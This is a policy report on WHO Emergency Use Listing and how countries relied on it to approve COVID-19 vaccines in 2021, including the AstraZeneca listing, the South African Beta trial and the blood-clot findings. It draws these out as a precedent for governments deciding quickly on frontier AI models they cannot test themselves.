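# Emergency reliance on WHO vaccine listing during COVID-19 as a precedent for fast AI decisions

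## How WHO Emergency Use Listing works and what relying on it means

Emergency Use Listing (EUL) is the World Health Organization (WHO) procedure for assessing vaccines, medicines and diagnostic tests that are not yet licensed, for use in a public health emergency. A listing is temporary and based on incomplete evidence. It is advice to governments and the agencies that buy for them, and does not itself authorize a product. In 2021, most countries nevertheless allowed COVID-19 vaccines in based on a WHO listing or an emergency decision by one of a few well-resourced regulators, without reviewing the full evidence themselves.

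Many countries had little choice but to rely on WHO's listing. A national regulator with few reviewers might have days to decide on a vaccine whose file would take it months to review, while specialists elsewhere had already reviewed the same file. Governments faced a similar problem in 2026, when AI companies released new models that most states could not test. How much the vaccine experience can help them depends first on what WHO checked and what it left to others.

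### What a regulator decides, and what it can borrow

A medicines regulator decides whether a company may supply a product in its country, for which patients and on what terms. Its reviewers assess quality (whether the factory makes the same product every time), safety, and efficacy (whether the product worked in trials). States give this job to a specialist body because patients can rarely judge a medicine for themselves, as WHO's *Good regulatory practices in the regulation of medical products* explains at the start.

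National regulators normally wait for complete trials before granting full approval. An emergency authorization is a regulator's temporary permission to use a product before those trials are complete. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issues Emergency Use Authorizations. Britain allowed temporary supply of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine under Regulation 174 of its medicines rules, as the *Summary of the Public Assessment Report* for that vaccine explains. The European Union used a conditional marketing authorization, on the advice of the European Medicines Agency (EMA).

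WHO and others accepted the reviews of some regulators, such as the FDA and the EMA, as a basis for their own decisions. In 2021 these regulators were usually called stringent regulatory authorities. WHO was already planning in 2019 to replace that label with "WHO Listed Authority", a status that depends on formal benchmarking of the regulator's capacity. Its documents from the pandemic use both terms.

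Accepting another body's review in this way is called reliance. Under the definition that WHO's expert committee adopted in October 2020, a regulator gives significant weight to an assessment by another regulator or trusted institution, but makes its own decision and remains "independent, responsible and accountable" for the result (WHO 2020, meeting slides). In this report, the reference evaluator is the body whose assessment others use, and a relying state is a country that bases its decision on that assessment.

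Reliance comes in weaker and stronger forms. An appendix to WHO's 2021 guidance describes a scheme for products WHO has already approved for UN purchase. Participating regulators, mostly in poorer countries, can get the unredacted assessment and inspection reports if the manufacturer consents, and are then expected to decide within 90 days. Mexico's regulator goes further and unilaterally recognizes marketing authorizations from certain foreign authorities. A regulator that has only the verdict can do little except accept or refuse it, because it needs the full report to look for places where its own population or clinics differ from those the first reviewers had in mind.

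WHO listing affected the supply of vaccines as well as regulators' opinions of them. COVAX was the international scheme that bought and distributed COVID-19 vaccines, largely to lower-income countries. When WHO listed its first COVID-19 vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, on 31 December 2020, it said that the listing let countries speed up their own approvals and let UNICEF and the Pan American Health Organization buy the vaccine (WHO, 2020).

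### The procedure, step by step

WHO devised the forerunner of EUL during the 2014–2016 Ebola epidemic. Companies submitted two Ebola vaccines, and WHO listed neither, according to its *Emergency Use Listing Procedure* (2020). A 2017 consultation in Geneva called for criteria fixed in advance and for clarity about how far WHO would depend on national regulators. WHO published the revised procedure in January 2020. On 13 November 2020, a new oral polio vaccine became the first vaccine listed under it, one day after Indonesia's regulator authorized the vaccine for emergency use (Kurji, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, *Novel Oral Polio Vaccine Type 2 Use for Polio Outbreak Response*, 2024).

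WHO made most COVID-19 listings under the 13 December 2020 version of the procedure. A later version, WHO's *Emergency Use Listing Procedure* (2022), dated 9 August, kept the same stages and added sections on disputes and on WHO's legal immunity. Under both versions, experts are meant to do most of the work before an emergency, leaving only a short final decision once one begins. This was not possible for COVID-19 because the virus was new, so WHO had to carry out the preparatory stages during the emergency.

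**Eligibility.** The disease must be serious or immediately life-threatening and capable of causing an outbreak, and existing products must have failed to eradicate it or prevent outbreaks. The manufacturer must follow good manufacturing practice, and the remaining trials must already be under way when it applies for emergency listing. It must also promise to finish developing the product and then apply for prequalification, WHO's ordinary assessment of licensed products. WHO can consider a product that does not meet one of these conditions if the company justifies the exception. Participation is voluntary, so a vaccine may be missing from the list because nobody submitted it.

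**Submission.** The company sends WHO data on manufacturing, animal studies and human trials, along with a plan for monitoring side effects. During COVID-19, it could send each part as it became ready, which is called rolling submission. BioNTech sent packages for the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine (generic name tozinameran) on 20 November and on 9, 11 and 24 December 2020, according to WHO's *Recommendation for an Emergency Use Listing of Tozinameran* (2020). WHO listed the vaccine 41 days after the first package.

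An emergency listing requires less proof than a licence. Under WHO's *Emergency Use Listing Procedure for vaccines*, the data must show a "reasonable likelihood" that the vaccine's quality, safety and efficacy are acceptable, and that its benefits in the emergency will outweigh the foreseeable risks and uncertainties. The August 2022 text allows WHO to accept immune response data in place of human efficacy results, provided that trials are running to confirm that the immune response predicts protection. The Pfizer-BioNTech file was much stronger than this minimum. Among 36,523 trial participants, there were 8 cases of COVID-19 in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group, an efficacy of 95 percent. However, the median follow-up was two months, so nobody could yet say how long protection would last. Thiel, Selwyn and colleagues (2021), in *Recommendations for acceleration of vaccine development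 and emergency use filings for COVID-19*, warn developers that WHO still holds factories to established commercial standards.

For vaccines, the Product Evaluation Group is a panel of at most ten outside experts in fields such as production, clinical assessment and side-effect monitoring. It normally has three months for its first review, or one month if the file arrives during an emergency. The panel sends questions to the company through WHO staff, never directly, and there can be several rounds. It then writes a report that rates the balance of benefit and risk as positive or negative.

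A second panel, the **Technical Advisory Group**, reads that report and considers the broader question of whether the product should be used in this emergency, and under what conditions. WHO's *Terms of Reference for the Technical Advisory Group on Emergency Use Listing* (2020) allows up to 11 members, who may not take instructions from any government. They normally decide by consensus, and the meeting report records minority opinions. The procedure gives them about five working days.

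Both panels only advise, and WHO decides whether to list a vaccine. It then publishes a summary report and may also publish refusals. According to Thiel and colleagues, WHO usually reaches a decision within 90 days.

After listing, the company must meet its commitments by set dates. BioNTech committed to submit the final report of its main trial, with up to two years of follow-up, by December 2023, and to report the outcomes of pregnancies among trial participants. A company that misses its commitments can lose the listing. WHO's *Post EUL submissions procedure* (2022) also requires the company to get WHO's approval for major changes, such as a new factory, before the changed product can be supplied through COVAX or the UN.

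**Expiry and withdrawal.** A listing generally lasts 12 months. WHO reassesses it then, or sooner if new data could change the decision, and can extend it. WHO can remove a product from the list if the evidence no longer supports listing it or when the emergency ends. If a company does not properly address a safety or quality problem, WHO can warn purchasers, and if the problem persists, it can restrict or revoke the listing.

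These powers depend on somebody noticing the problem. WHO gets its information partly from manufacturers and partly from the surveillance systems of the countries using the product. The reviewers of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine noted with concern that regions such as Africa and Latin America lacked adequate structures for collecting reports of side effects, and they asked the company to run safety studies outside the EU and the United States. The states that most needed to rely on WHO's judgement were often the least able to supply the data that would correct it.

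### The chain of reliance

WHO also drew on earlier reviews. Its stated policy is to avoid repeating work that a competent regulator has already done, so the depth of its own review varies. The August 2022 text sorts vaccines as follows.

| Situation | What WHO reviews |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer already has a prequalified vaccine, and a stringent authority has authorized the new one for emergency use and shares its reports | The authority's reports, plus programmatic aspects |
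| The manufacturer already has a prequalified vaccine, but there is no such authorization or no agreement to share reports | The company's application, in an abridged review, plus programmatic aspects |
| The manufacturer has no prequalified vaccine | The company's application in full, a WHO inspection, and programmatic aspects |

"Programmatic aspects" are the features that determine whether an ordinary clinic can use the product: dosage, storage temperature, preservative and type of syringe. A regulator in a rich country has no reason to examine these for other countries, but WHO always does. Rodriguez (2021), a WHO official presenting the procedure to vaccine manufacturers, describes the abbreviated route similarly, with mature regulators overseeing the product and WHO evaluating the programmatic side.

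WHO seems to have applied such criteria flexibly. Moderna had never marketed a vaccine before COVID-19, which would put it in the bottom row. Yet WHO marked Moderna's vaccine for the "abridged procedure relying on EMA" in a status table of 23 March 2021 (WHO, 2021).

The Pfizer-BioNTech listing shows how closely WHO could work with its regulator of reference, the EMA. BioNTech sent its data to WHO and the EMA in parallel, and WHO took part in EMA meetings and could read the company's answers to the EMA's questions. WHO credits this access, along with its own assessment, with resolving the outstanding issues on quality. The clinical part of the file still had gaps. As of 22 December, the company had not answered questions WHO had sent four days earlier, and the EMA committee's approval document was not yet available. Both panels still recommended listing, on condition that the missing information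 followed. They had examined the trial data themselves, but they probably would not have accepted those gaps without considerable confidence in the EMA.

But WHO also made its own assessment. The company had written its risk management plan for Europe and the United States, and WHO's reviewers found the plan's safety monitoring insufficient for poorer countries. They added vaccine administration errors to the list of potential risks and cautioned that the trial results might not fully apply to populations with more malnutrition or other infections.

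In WHO slides on the vaccine pathway, Mubangizi (2023) shows the dossier going through the regulator in charge of oversight, followed by reliance on WHO and, last, approval in the country of use. Thiel and colleagues observe that many governments with young regulatory systems already relied on WHO's prequalification programme when deciding what to buy, so EUL extended an existing practice to products with less evidence.

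The number of countries that approved a vaccine is therefore a poor measure of how many times anyone checked it. If fifty approvals all go back to one EMA review, then the EMA examined the trial data in depth, WHO took a second look with poorer settings in mind, and fifty countries decided whether to trust them. A mistake in the first review could affect all fifty approvals.

The chain does not have to begin with a stringent authority. WHO's *Q&A for Guidelines on Emergency Use Listing Procedure* (2020) says that a listing does not require prior emergency authorization, and the table above covers vaccines that no stringent authority has authorized. WHO is the main reviewer for those vaccines. Kurji and colleagues write that a listing is contingent on a prior emergency authorization, usually from the country of manufacture, but this describes the polio vaccine's case rather than a general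 rule.

### What a listing does not do in law

WHO cannot authorize a medicine in any country. Under the August 2022 procedure, every applicant signs a letter acknowledging that WHO has no mandate to issue approvals, certificates or licences, and that only national authorities decide whether to allow emergency use. Under the December 2020 version, member states also had the "sole prerogative" of using a listing as the basis for an authorization. A government may refuse a listed vaccine or authorize one that WHO has not listed.

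The disclaimers are surprisingly broad for a document that so many governments used. WHO does not endorse the products on its list, gives no warranty that they are safe or effective, and accepts no liability for injury or death from their use. It does not promise that a listed product will keep meeting the requirements or that using it is lawful in any particular country. It also keeps its immunity from national courts. A manufacturer can appeal a decision up to WHO's Director-General, whose ruling is final.

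The relying state therefore remains responsible, as it does under the definition of reliance. This is odd for a regulator that could not have carried out the review, because it must answer for a judgement it had limited means to check. WHO's procedure helps somewhat. WHO reserves the right to share its full reports with the authorities of any interested member state, subject to commercial confidentiality, so a regulator can ask WHO for the reasoning behind a listing.

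### The question for frontier AI

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at the time. Pre-deployment evaluation means testing such a model for dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards before its release. Few governments can do this. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models but has no legal power to demand access to them. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body within the Commerce Department. Some developers release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and such a release cannot be reversed. WHO wrote its procedure for medical products, so any lesson for AI is an inference from another field. The question, first for vaccines and then for AI models, is whether a state that cannot test a product itself can decide soundly and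 quickly using another body's assessment, and what it needs from that body to do so.

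## The AstraZeneca listing of February 2021: 101 territories cleared it within 15 days

On 15 February 2021, WHO listed two versions of the vaccine that AstraZeneca had developed with Oxford University. SK Bioscience made one in South Korea, and the Serum Institute of India made the other under the name Covishield. Within 15 days, 101 countries and territories had cleared the vaccine for use or import.

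More than 50 countries, including Britain, India, Argentina and Mexico, had authorized the AstraZeneca vaccine before WHO listed it, according to WHYY's *UN authorizes AstraZeneca’s COVID vaccine for emergency use*. WHO's regulator of reference for Covishield, the Serum Institute's version, was India's, which had authorized it on 3 January. WHO listed Covishield 33 days after the Serum Institute sent its manufacturing data on 13 January. According to WHO's *Recommendation for an Emergency Use Listing* for Covishield (2021), WHO's reviewers also discussed the file with scientists at Health Canada and treated some of their own clinical questions as covered by answers AstraZeneca had already given the EMA.

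States that relied on the listing in February 2021 were accepting evidence that was good enough for an emergency but had obvious gaps. Two standard doses had an efficacy of 62 percent, with a plausible range of 40 to 76 percent. Nine people in the trials' control groups were hospitalised with COVID-19, compared with none of the vaccinated from 22 days after the first dose. Too few people over 65 had fallen ill to estimate efficacy at that age. The trials had excluded pregnant women and people with severe immune deficiency. WHO's reviewers also judged the company's routine safety monitoring inadequate to fill these gaps, and recommended listing on condition that the company did more.

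### Three routes to a decision

*Strengthening Vaccine Regulation* (Ostad Ali Dehaghi, Khadem Broojerdi and colleagues, 2025) provides most of what is known about the national decisions. WHO staff wrote the study with officials from the regulators of Indonesia, Pakistan, Canada and Ghana. It covers the regulators of all 194 WHO member states between February 2021 and March 2022. The approval dates come mainly from the COVAX Tracker, a database set up during the pandemic to follow approvals and deliveries. Contacts at the regulators also filled in questionnaires, which the team had tried out on the first 20. Seven specialists searched published documents.

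WHO rates national regulators on a four-level scale of maturity. Of the 194 regulators studied, 111 were at the lowest level, which means their countries had only some elements of a regulatory system, and only 25 had reached the top. Most of the world's regulators could not realistically have done a full review of a new vaccine in a few weeks.

Ostad Ali Dehaghi and colleagues found that countries took one of three routes:

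- **Import permit or recognition.** The country accepted a WHO listing or a stringent authority's authorization as sufficient, and the regulator, health ministry or cabinet let the vaccine in. This typically took 1 to 5 days.
- **A national decision based on others' assessments.** The regulator issued its own emergency or conditional authorization after considering the work of WHO or a stringent authority. This took 5 to 30 days.
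- **Independent assessment.** The company filed its data with the regulator, which evaluated them itself or shared the work with other regulators in its region. This was the slowest route, though the study gives no range of days for it.

Only the middle route clearly fits WHO's definition of reliance. A cabinet that issues an import permit because WHO has listed a vaccine has legally made a decision, but it has hardly assessed anything.

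The study's count of countries on each route is less reliable than its description of the routes. Its regional breakdown assigns only 153 of the 194 states to a route. It puts 34 in the independent group and counts "collective regional evaluation" as independent, which presumably includes EU members that adopted the EMA's conclusion. All 34 are in Europe, although India's regulator had authorized Covishield before WHO did and served as WHO's reference for it.

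### The first 15 days

In all, 145 countries and territories were seeking vaccines through COVAX. Within 15 days of the listing, 101 of them had granted an import permit or approved the vaccine. Another 21 had not approved it but relied on at least one expedited pathway, and 23 had done neither. Of the 101, 28 needed only an import permit, and 63 approved the vaccine two to seven days after the listing. Those two figures add up to 91, and Ostad Ali Dehaghi and colleagues do not explain the difference.

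This was faster than WHO had hoped. In December 2020, *WHO Regulatory alignment on COVID-19 vaccines* (Rodriguez, 2020) gave one month from listing to national decision as the best case. Seventy percent of the COVAX recipients took half that time or less.

It is harder to tell how much of the speed came from the listing. Some of the 101 may have been among the 50 or more countries that had authorized the vaccine earlier, and the study does not separate them. WHO also told regulators that they could rely directly on a stringent authority's emergency authorization instead of a listing, as WHO's *COVID-19 Vaccine ChAdOx1-S [recombinant]* explains. Britain had authorized the vaccine in December and the EU in January, so countries could have relied on those decisions instead.

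It is also unclear why 44 recipients had not cleared the vaccine by day 15. Drawing on other research, Ostad Ali Dehaghi and colleagues link slow approvals to politics, institutional inefficiency and separate purchase deals outside COVAX. But the 44 would include both a careful regulator that wanted better data on older people and one that lacked the staff to approve the vaccine.

### Why a fast approval is not evidence of a good review

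The study also found that richer countries and those with stronger regulators tended to approve the vaccine more slowly. Approval time had a Spearman's rank correlation of 0.36 with national income and 0.51 with regulatory maturity. This measure runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when countries that rank high on one scale tend to rank high on the other.

Ostad Ali Dehaghi and colleagues offer a convincing explanation. Mature regulators were usually the first to evaluate a vaccine and had to examine everything, while most poorer countries only had to process an import permit. Canada's scientists, for example, had discussed Covishield with WHO's reviewers before the listing, yet Health Canada did not authorize the AstraZeneca vaccine until 26 February, later than the 63 territories that approved it within a week.

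Part of the correlation also comes from how the study measured speed. It describes approval time as a number of days, but the calculation ranks countries on a six-step scale. The first step is "Requires import permit only", regardless of when the permit arrived, and the last is for countries with neither an approval nor an expedited pathway. A country that had arranged to do no review of its own therefore ranked fastest.

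The 101 clearances show that countries could act on another body's assessment within days, but not that they decided well. The study did not measure whether a regulator read WHO's report, questioned the company or set conditions for its own clinics. It counts both a permit signed on the first day and one granted after six days of reviewing the file as successes.

The study has other weaknesses, some of them acknowledged in the paper. Some countries did not respond, and regulators self-reported some of the data. The analysis also leaves out vaccines that had only national approval, so it misses much of what regulators did in the pandemic.

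WHO's authorship matters most for the conclusion that its listings were "essential" to timely approval, because WHO was assessing its own programme. There is little reason to doubt the approval dates, but the study has no comparison group, so it cannot show how quickly the same countries would have acted if they had only British, European or Indian decisions to rely on. A 2021 report from a coalition of leading regulators also calls WHO's model successful, but WHO served as secretariat for the drafting, and the 194-regulator study's lead author was one of the report's contributors.

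*A scoping review of authorisation pathway for COVID-19 vaccines among selected countries* (Suphap, Luksameesate and colleagues, 2025) was written outside WHO, by staff at Thailand's medicines regulator and Thai universities. It compares 24 authorization pathways in 20 countries, using published articles and official documents. It selected countries with a stringent regulator, a vaccine industry or an early rollout, so 12 of the 20 were high-income and none were low-income. The sample has little overlap with the countries that depended most on COVAX.

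Suphap and colleagues also used a different starting point. They counted from the company's application to the approval of a country's first COVID-19 vaccine, and report a range of 10 days in Singapore to 84 in Australia. For the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, emergency authorization took 39.5 days on average, and about 16 days where countries combined it with reliance or recognition. These averages may be unreliable because only 12 countries had both dates available and the table behind them contains errors. Canada is listed at 90 days, which is outside the stated range, and the Philippines at 21 days, though the two dates shown are 40 days apart.

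Still, both studies found that borrowing an assessment saves time and that poorer countries do it more. WHO was less dominant in the Thai review, appearing as a reference in four countries' rules, while the United States and the EU each appeared in six. Suphap and colleagues looked only at the approval process and left the question of how regulators evaluated the files to future research. Neither study has evidence on the quality of the borrowed decisions.

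### How WHO got the files to regulators

A company normally has to apply in each country where it wants to supply a vaccine. No manufacturer could do that in more than 100 countries at once, and many regulators never received an application. WHO instead sent regulators the file it had already reviewed.

*Deep dive report on the review of provisions and procedures for emergency* (2021), by the International Coalition of Medicines Regulatory Authorities (ICMRA), explains the arrangement. The manufacturer consented to share its data, and each regulator signed a confidentiality agreement with WHO. The regulator could then open the company's dossier and WHO's assessment reports on a secure portal. In most countries, this removed the need for a separate submission.

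WHO also helped regulators use what they received. It ran workshops on the outcome of each review, met with countries individually and helped with shipment documents. By October 2021, according to Rodriguez, it had shared more than 400 reports with over 100 countries, rich and poor. Some regulators had been involved from the start, as WHO had asked countries in every region, including Ghana, Brazil and Indonesia, to nominate people for its reviews in 2020. Evaluators from several national regulators worked on the Covishield file, partly to raise concerns that an Indian review aimed at Indian conditions might miss.

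Not every country had access to the dossiers. Lapujade (2022), in *WHO PQ*, reported that as of November 2022, 81 countries had access to the dossier for the South Korean version of the AstraZeneca vaccine and 58 had access to the one for Covishield. Across all the listed vaccines, 101 countries had access to at least one dossier. (The match with the number of early clearances is a coincidence.) By February 2022, 142 countries and territories had approved the AstraZeneca vaccine, so at least 41 of them did so without WHO's dossier. Some were rich countries with files of their own, while others probably accepted WHO's decision without seeing the evidence behind it.

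The regulators that decided first may have had the least documentation to review. The published version of WHO's Covishield assessment is dated 26 February, 11 days after the listing, so in the first week a regulator without access to the portal may have had little more than the announcement.

National regulators saved further time by dropping their own checks. Ostad Ali Dehaghi and colleagues list waiving tests on imported products, inspecting remotely and releasing batches after reviewing only summary paperwork. These measures made sense when a competent laboratory had already tested the same batch, but they also removed a country's last chance to catch a fault before the vaccine reached its clinics.

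Regulators had to clear later changes to the AstraZeneca vaccine as well as the original product. Eight sites made the active substance and twelve produced the finished vaccine, and by February 2022 regulators had issued 1,485 clearances for it. A country that relied on WHO in February 2021 would need help with many more decisions after the first.

### The pressure to say yes

Countries that depended on COVAX were under pressure to act quickly on WHO's assessment. COVAX would supply a vaccine only after WHO had listed it, as WHO (2021) said when it announced the AstraZeneca decision. The next day Gavi (2021), the vaccine alliance that managed COVAX, said that each recipient had to authorize the vaccine nationally and sign an indemnity agreement with the manufacturer. Lower-income countries also needed an approved plan for distributing the doses. COVAX would ship to countries as they met these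 conditions, with some early deliveries in late February and most of the first round in March.

A country with a slow regulator could therefore lose a place near the front of the queue. The pandemic had killed at least 2.4 million people by then, and many countries had not begun vaccinating. Quick approval was still defensible on the evidence available in February. WHO's reviewers had already noted signs that some variants could escape vaccines, and the findings on rare blood clots came later. But if a country had no other vaccine supply, its regulator would have found it hard to ask for more data, even if it had good questions.

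Approval did not guarantee doses, either. UN News' *COVID-19 equitable vaccine scheme reaches more than 100 countries and economies* reported that COVAX had reached that many by April 2021, but that supply had fallen short in March and April. Ostad Ali Dehaghi and colleagues note that most low- and middle-income countries had lower vaccination rates despite their faster approvals, because of limited supply and weak delivery systems.

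The indemnity agreements settled who would pay if the vaccine injured people. The Congressional Research Service (2021), which advises the US Congress, reported that manufacturers could not get normal liability insurance for such new products, and that some blocked governments from exporting doses to countries without indemnity arrangements. Under the terms planned in Gavi's working draft, *Additional Information on Indemnification for COVAX AMC Participants* (2020), a recipient country would pay any court award against the manufacturer, donors or distributors for losses from the vaccine's use. It would not have to pay for wilful misconduct, gross negligence or defects caused by a failure to follow manufacturing rules.

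According to the O'Neill Institute's *Checklist of Key Principles for Ensuring Legislative, Regulatory, or Ministerial Authority*, the agreement required recipient governments to provide unlimited indemnity. Some countries had no law that allowed such a promise. In New Zealand, a minister who gave an indemnity above $10 million had to explain it to the legislature.

COVAX did ease the burden for 92 lower-income economies through a no-fault programme. It would pay a lump sum to people with unexpected serious side effects, without requiring them to prove that anyone had made a mistake. Accepting the money settled the claim, but an injured person could refuse it and go to court. Health Policy Watch reported that a levy of $0.10 per dose financed the programme. The claims website was due to open by 31 March, about a month after the first planned deliveries.

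Even so, these terms put much of the legal risk on the relying state, which had checked the vaccine least. That state already had to answer for the decision, and now it also had to cover court awards.

### India's rule of April 2021

India was WHO's reference evaluator for Covishield in February, and two months later it began relying on others' evaluations itself. On 13 April, during the world's biggest surge in cases up to then, its Ministry of Health and Family Welfare's *Centre fast tracks Emergency Approvals for foreign produced COVID-19 Vaccines* (2021) announced a faster approval route for foreign vaccines. A vaccine could qualify if the US, EU, British or Japanese regulator had authorized it for emergency use, or if WHO had listed it.

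India had previously required companies to run a small local trial before they applied, to check whether foreign results held for the local population. The new rule moved this bridging trial to after approval. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, reported that the regulator would process an application within three working days. Doctors would then observe the first 100 recipients for seven days before wider use could begin.

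India's rule had an advantage over case-by-case reliance because it named the trusted evaluators and fixed the deadline before any application arrived. It also kept a local check, but a weak one, since a side effect that strikes one person in 1,000 would be absent from a group of 100 about nine times out of ten. On 1 June India loosened the rule again for well-established vaccines. The regulator could now relax the bridging trial and its own batch tests if a national laboratory in the country of origin had certified the batch, according to Legality Simplified's *CDSCO issues guidance for approval of Covid-19 vaccines for restricted use*.

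India's regulator could process an application in three days, but it could not decide who would pay for vaccine injuries. Pfizer and Moderna wanted indemnity, and Scrip's *The Indemnity Calculus For Covid-19 Vaccines, India’s Path Ahead* describes that demand as a key sticking point for supplies.

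## When new evidence arrived: the Beta variant, blood clots and a contaminated factory

A regulator that relies on another body's assessment also needs to know when that assessment goes out of date. In the first half of 2021, countries that had relied on outside assessments of COVID-19 vaccines received three pieces of bad news. A trial in South Africa cast doubt on the AstraZeneca vaccine's protection against the new Beta variant, European doctors reported rare blood clots after the same vaccine, and a factory in Baltimore contaminated a batch of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. These countries had to decide quickly whether to stop using the vaccines, often by watching regulators in countries with different epidemics and more vaccines to choose from.

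### A local trial against a foreign assessment

South Africa authorized Covishield, the Serum Institute's version of the AstraZeneca vaccine, on 22 January 2021, more than three weeks before WHO listed it. The first million of 1.5 million doses arrived on 1 February, according to SAnews' *SA puts on hold AstraZeneca rollout* (2021). By then a variant called B.1.351, later named Beta, accounted for up to 90 percent of the country's new cases.

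South African researchers had been testing the vaccine since June 2020. They enrolled 2,026 HIV-negative adults under 65, according to an NHS summary of the trial, and gave half of them two doses of the vaccine and the other half a placebo. *AstraZeneca vaccine doesn't prevent B1351 COVID in early trial*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports that mild or moderate COVID-19 developed in 19 of 750 vaccinated people and 23 of 717 who had the placebo, counting from two weeks after the second dose. Efficacy was 21.9 percent (95 percent confidence interval −49.9 to 59.8). Beta caused 39 of the 42 cases, and efficacy against Beta alone was 10.4 percent (−76.8 to 54.8).

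These intervals are very wide. At one end, vaccinated people fell ill about 50 percent more often than unvaccinated people, and at the other, the vaccine prevented more than half of cases. The recommended minimum efficacy for emergency use was 50 percent, which lies just inside both intervals. So the trial suggested that the vaccine was unlikely to give useful protection against mild illness from Beta, but didn't rule it out. Laboratory tests supported this conclusion, because antibodies from vaccinated people were much less effective against Beta.

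The trial could not show whether the vaccine prevented severe disease. Participants were 30 years old on average, and none of those who fell ill needed hospital care. Participants had also received their doses three to five weeks apart, while WHO was about to recommend 8 to 12 weeks because longer gaps seemed to work better.

The health minister, Mkhize (2021), says in *Outcomes of the Coronavirus COVID-19 vaccine efficacy studies* that the government received the results on Friday 5 February. On Sunday the researchers made them public and the government halted the rollout. Mkhize defended buying the doses before the trial was finished, saying that waiting would have sent South Africa to the back of the line for scarce vaccines.

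WHO's immunization advisers met the next day. WHO's *Interim recommendations for use of the AZD1222 (ChAdOx1-S [recombinant]) vaccine against COVID-19* (2021), dated 10 February, recommended the vaccine "even if variants are present in a country" and advised each country to weigh the benefits and risks given its own epidemic. WHO listed the vaccine five days later. *AstraZeneca COVID vaccines receive WHO emergency use listing* (Oakes, 2021) reported that Katherine O'Brien of WHO pointed to "an absence of evidence" from the trial about severe disease and thought it plausible that the vaccine would still prevent many hospitalisations and deaths.

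COVAX had its own reason to defend the vaccine, because it planned to distribute nearly 350 million doses in the first half of the year. Gavi (2021) responded that the trial was small, that its participants were at low risk and that the gap between doses was too short. These criticisms were fair, and the researchers acknowledged that the trial could not show whether the vaccine prevented severe disease.

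WHO and South Africa could both have been right. WHO was judging whether the vaccine would do more good than harm worldwide, at a time when Beta was still uncommon in most places. South Africa was deciding what to give its health workers during an epidemic that was mostly Beta. It also had an alternative in the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, which had shown protection against the variant. SAHPRA, the South African regulator, had not yet approved that vaccine, but the government could start using it in a large study.

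There was also a case for continuing the AstraZeneca rollout. Salim Abdool Karim, a government adviser, argued for a "stepped approach", according to Healio's *South Africa halts AstraZeneca vaccine rollout over preliminary efficacy data* (2021). Devex's *Africa CDC offers a slightly different take on AstraZeneca rollout* described a version in which 100,000 people would receive the vaccine under observation. This might have produced the missing evidence on hospitalisation. In his statement, Mkhize instead committed the government to Johnson & Johnson for the first phase and said the AstraZeneca doses might be swapped before they expired on 30 April.

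After the result became public, the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's health agency, advised countries where Beta was not dominant to go ahead with the vaccine, and countries where it was dominant to prepare to use others. Devex reported that seven African countries had detected the variant, but only South Africa had shown that it was dominant. Many others had no laboratory that could sequence the virus and were sending samples abroad. The advice was sensible, but many governments could not tell which part of it applied to them.

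Eswatini refused the vaccine, while Kenya decided to use it. Eswatini is almost surrounded by South Africa, so even without sequencing it had good reason to suspect that it had the same epidemic. Kenya had also detected Beta, but a few cases did not show that the variant had become dominant.

The halt also damaged confidence at home. The chair of the parliamentary health committee spoke of "much confusion and panic about vaccines in general", according to the Parliament of South Africa. Continuing the rollout without comment probably would not have been better for trust, because newspapers had already reported the results.

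### Blood clots in Europe

On 10 March the EMA announced that four countries had suspended one batch of the AstraZeneca vaccine after reports from Austria of clots and bleeding. By 15 March, 11 European countries had stopped using the vaccine altogether, while Britain, Poland and the Czech Republic said they would continue, according to Africa CDC's *Statement to African Union Member States* (2021). On 17 March WHO (2021) advised everyone to continue, and pointed out that the countries still vaccinating had considered the same information as those that had stopped.

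Regulators' first reassurance about blood clots was too broad. The EMA had counted 30 clotting events among about 5 million vaccinated people, no more than it would expect without a vaccine. But the vaccine was causing a rare kind of clotting, now called thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS), in which the patient also has few platelets, the blood cells that help blood to clot. Because ordinary clots are common, regulators could easily miss TTS when they counted all clots together.

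On 18 March the EMA's safety committee reported separately on the rare kind of clot. It had reviewed 7 cases of clots in multiple blood vessels and 18 of clots in the veins that drain the brain, among about 20 million people vaccinated in Britain and the European Economic Area. It concluded that a causal link was possible but unproven, and that the benefits still outweighed the risks (Cyprus Press and Information Office, *COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca*, 2021). WHO's vaccine safety committee met on 16 and 19 March and also backed continued use, drawing on experience in Europe and on more than 27 million doses given in India (WHO, 2021). On 7 April the WHO committee called a causal link plausible but unconfirmed (WHO, 2021).

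The estimated risk kept rising. The March figures amount to roughly 1 case in 800,000 people. In late April the EMA put the risk at 1 in 100,000, and ICMRA and WHO's *Statement for healthcare professionals* (2022) gave about 2 in 100,000 after a first dose. The estimates use somewhat different definitions, and doctors probably reported more cases once they knew what to look for. The governments that paused in March had reacted to a real side effect that was more common than the first figures suggested.

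States that relied on WHO's listing would have struggled to detect the clotting risk themselves. In April, UN News reported WHO's worldwide count of 182 cases among more than 190 million doses, or about one per million, which is a tenth of the EMA's estimate two weeks later. Some of the gap may be a real difference between populations, but many of those doses had gone to countries whose surveillance would probably miss such a rare event.

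### One risk, several age limits

TTS appeared to affect younger people more, while COVID-19 was far more dangerous to older people. Governments therefore began to restrict the AstraZeneca vaccine by age, at different thresholds. Britain offered people under 30 another vaccine where it could, and Germany kept AstraZeneca mainly for people aged 60 and over. Australia, which had planned to rely heavily on AstraZeneca, made Pfizer the preferred vaccine for people under 50 (Medical Xpress, 2021).

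The right limit depends on how widely COVID-19 is spreading, so these limits are not necessarily inconsistent. On 23 April the EMA published an analysis to help governments set one. EMA's *AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine* compares the clot risk with the hospitalisations, intensive care admissions and deaths that the vaccine would prevent, by age group and at three infection rates. EMA's *Annex to Vaxzevria Art.5.3* (2021) (Vaxzevria is the vaccine's European brand name) assumes 80 percent effectiveness over four months. The last column below is a rough calculation from those assumptions and is not in the EMA's analysis.

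| Infection rate | Monthly infections per 100,000 people | When Europe had this rate | Infections the vaccine would prevent or make mild in four months, per 100,000 vaccinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 55 | September 2020 | about 180 |
| Medium | 401 | March 2021 | about 1,280 |
| High | 886 | January 2021 | about 2,840 |
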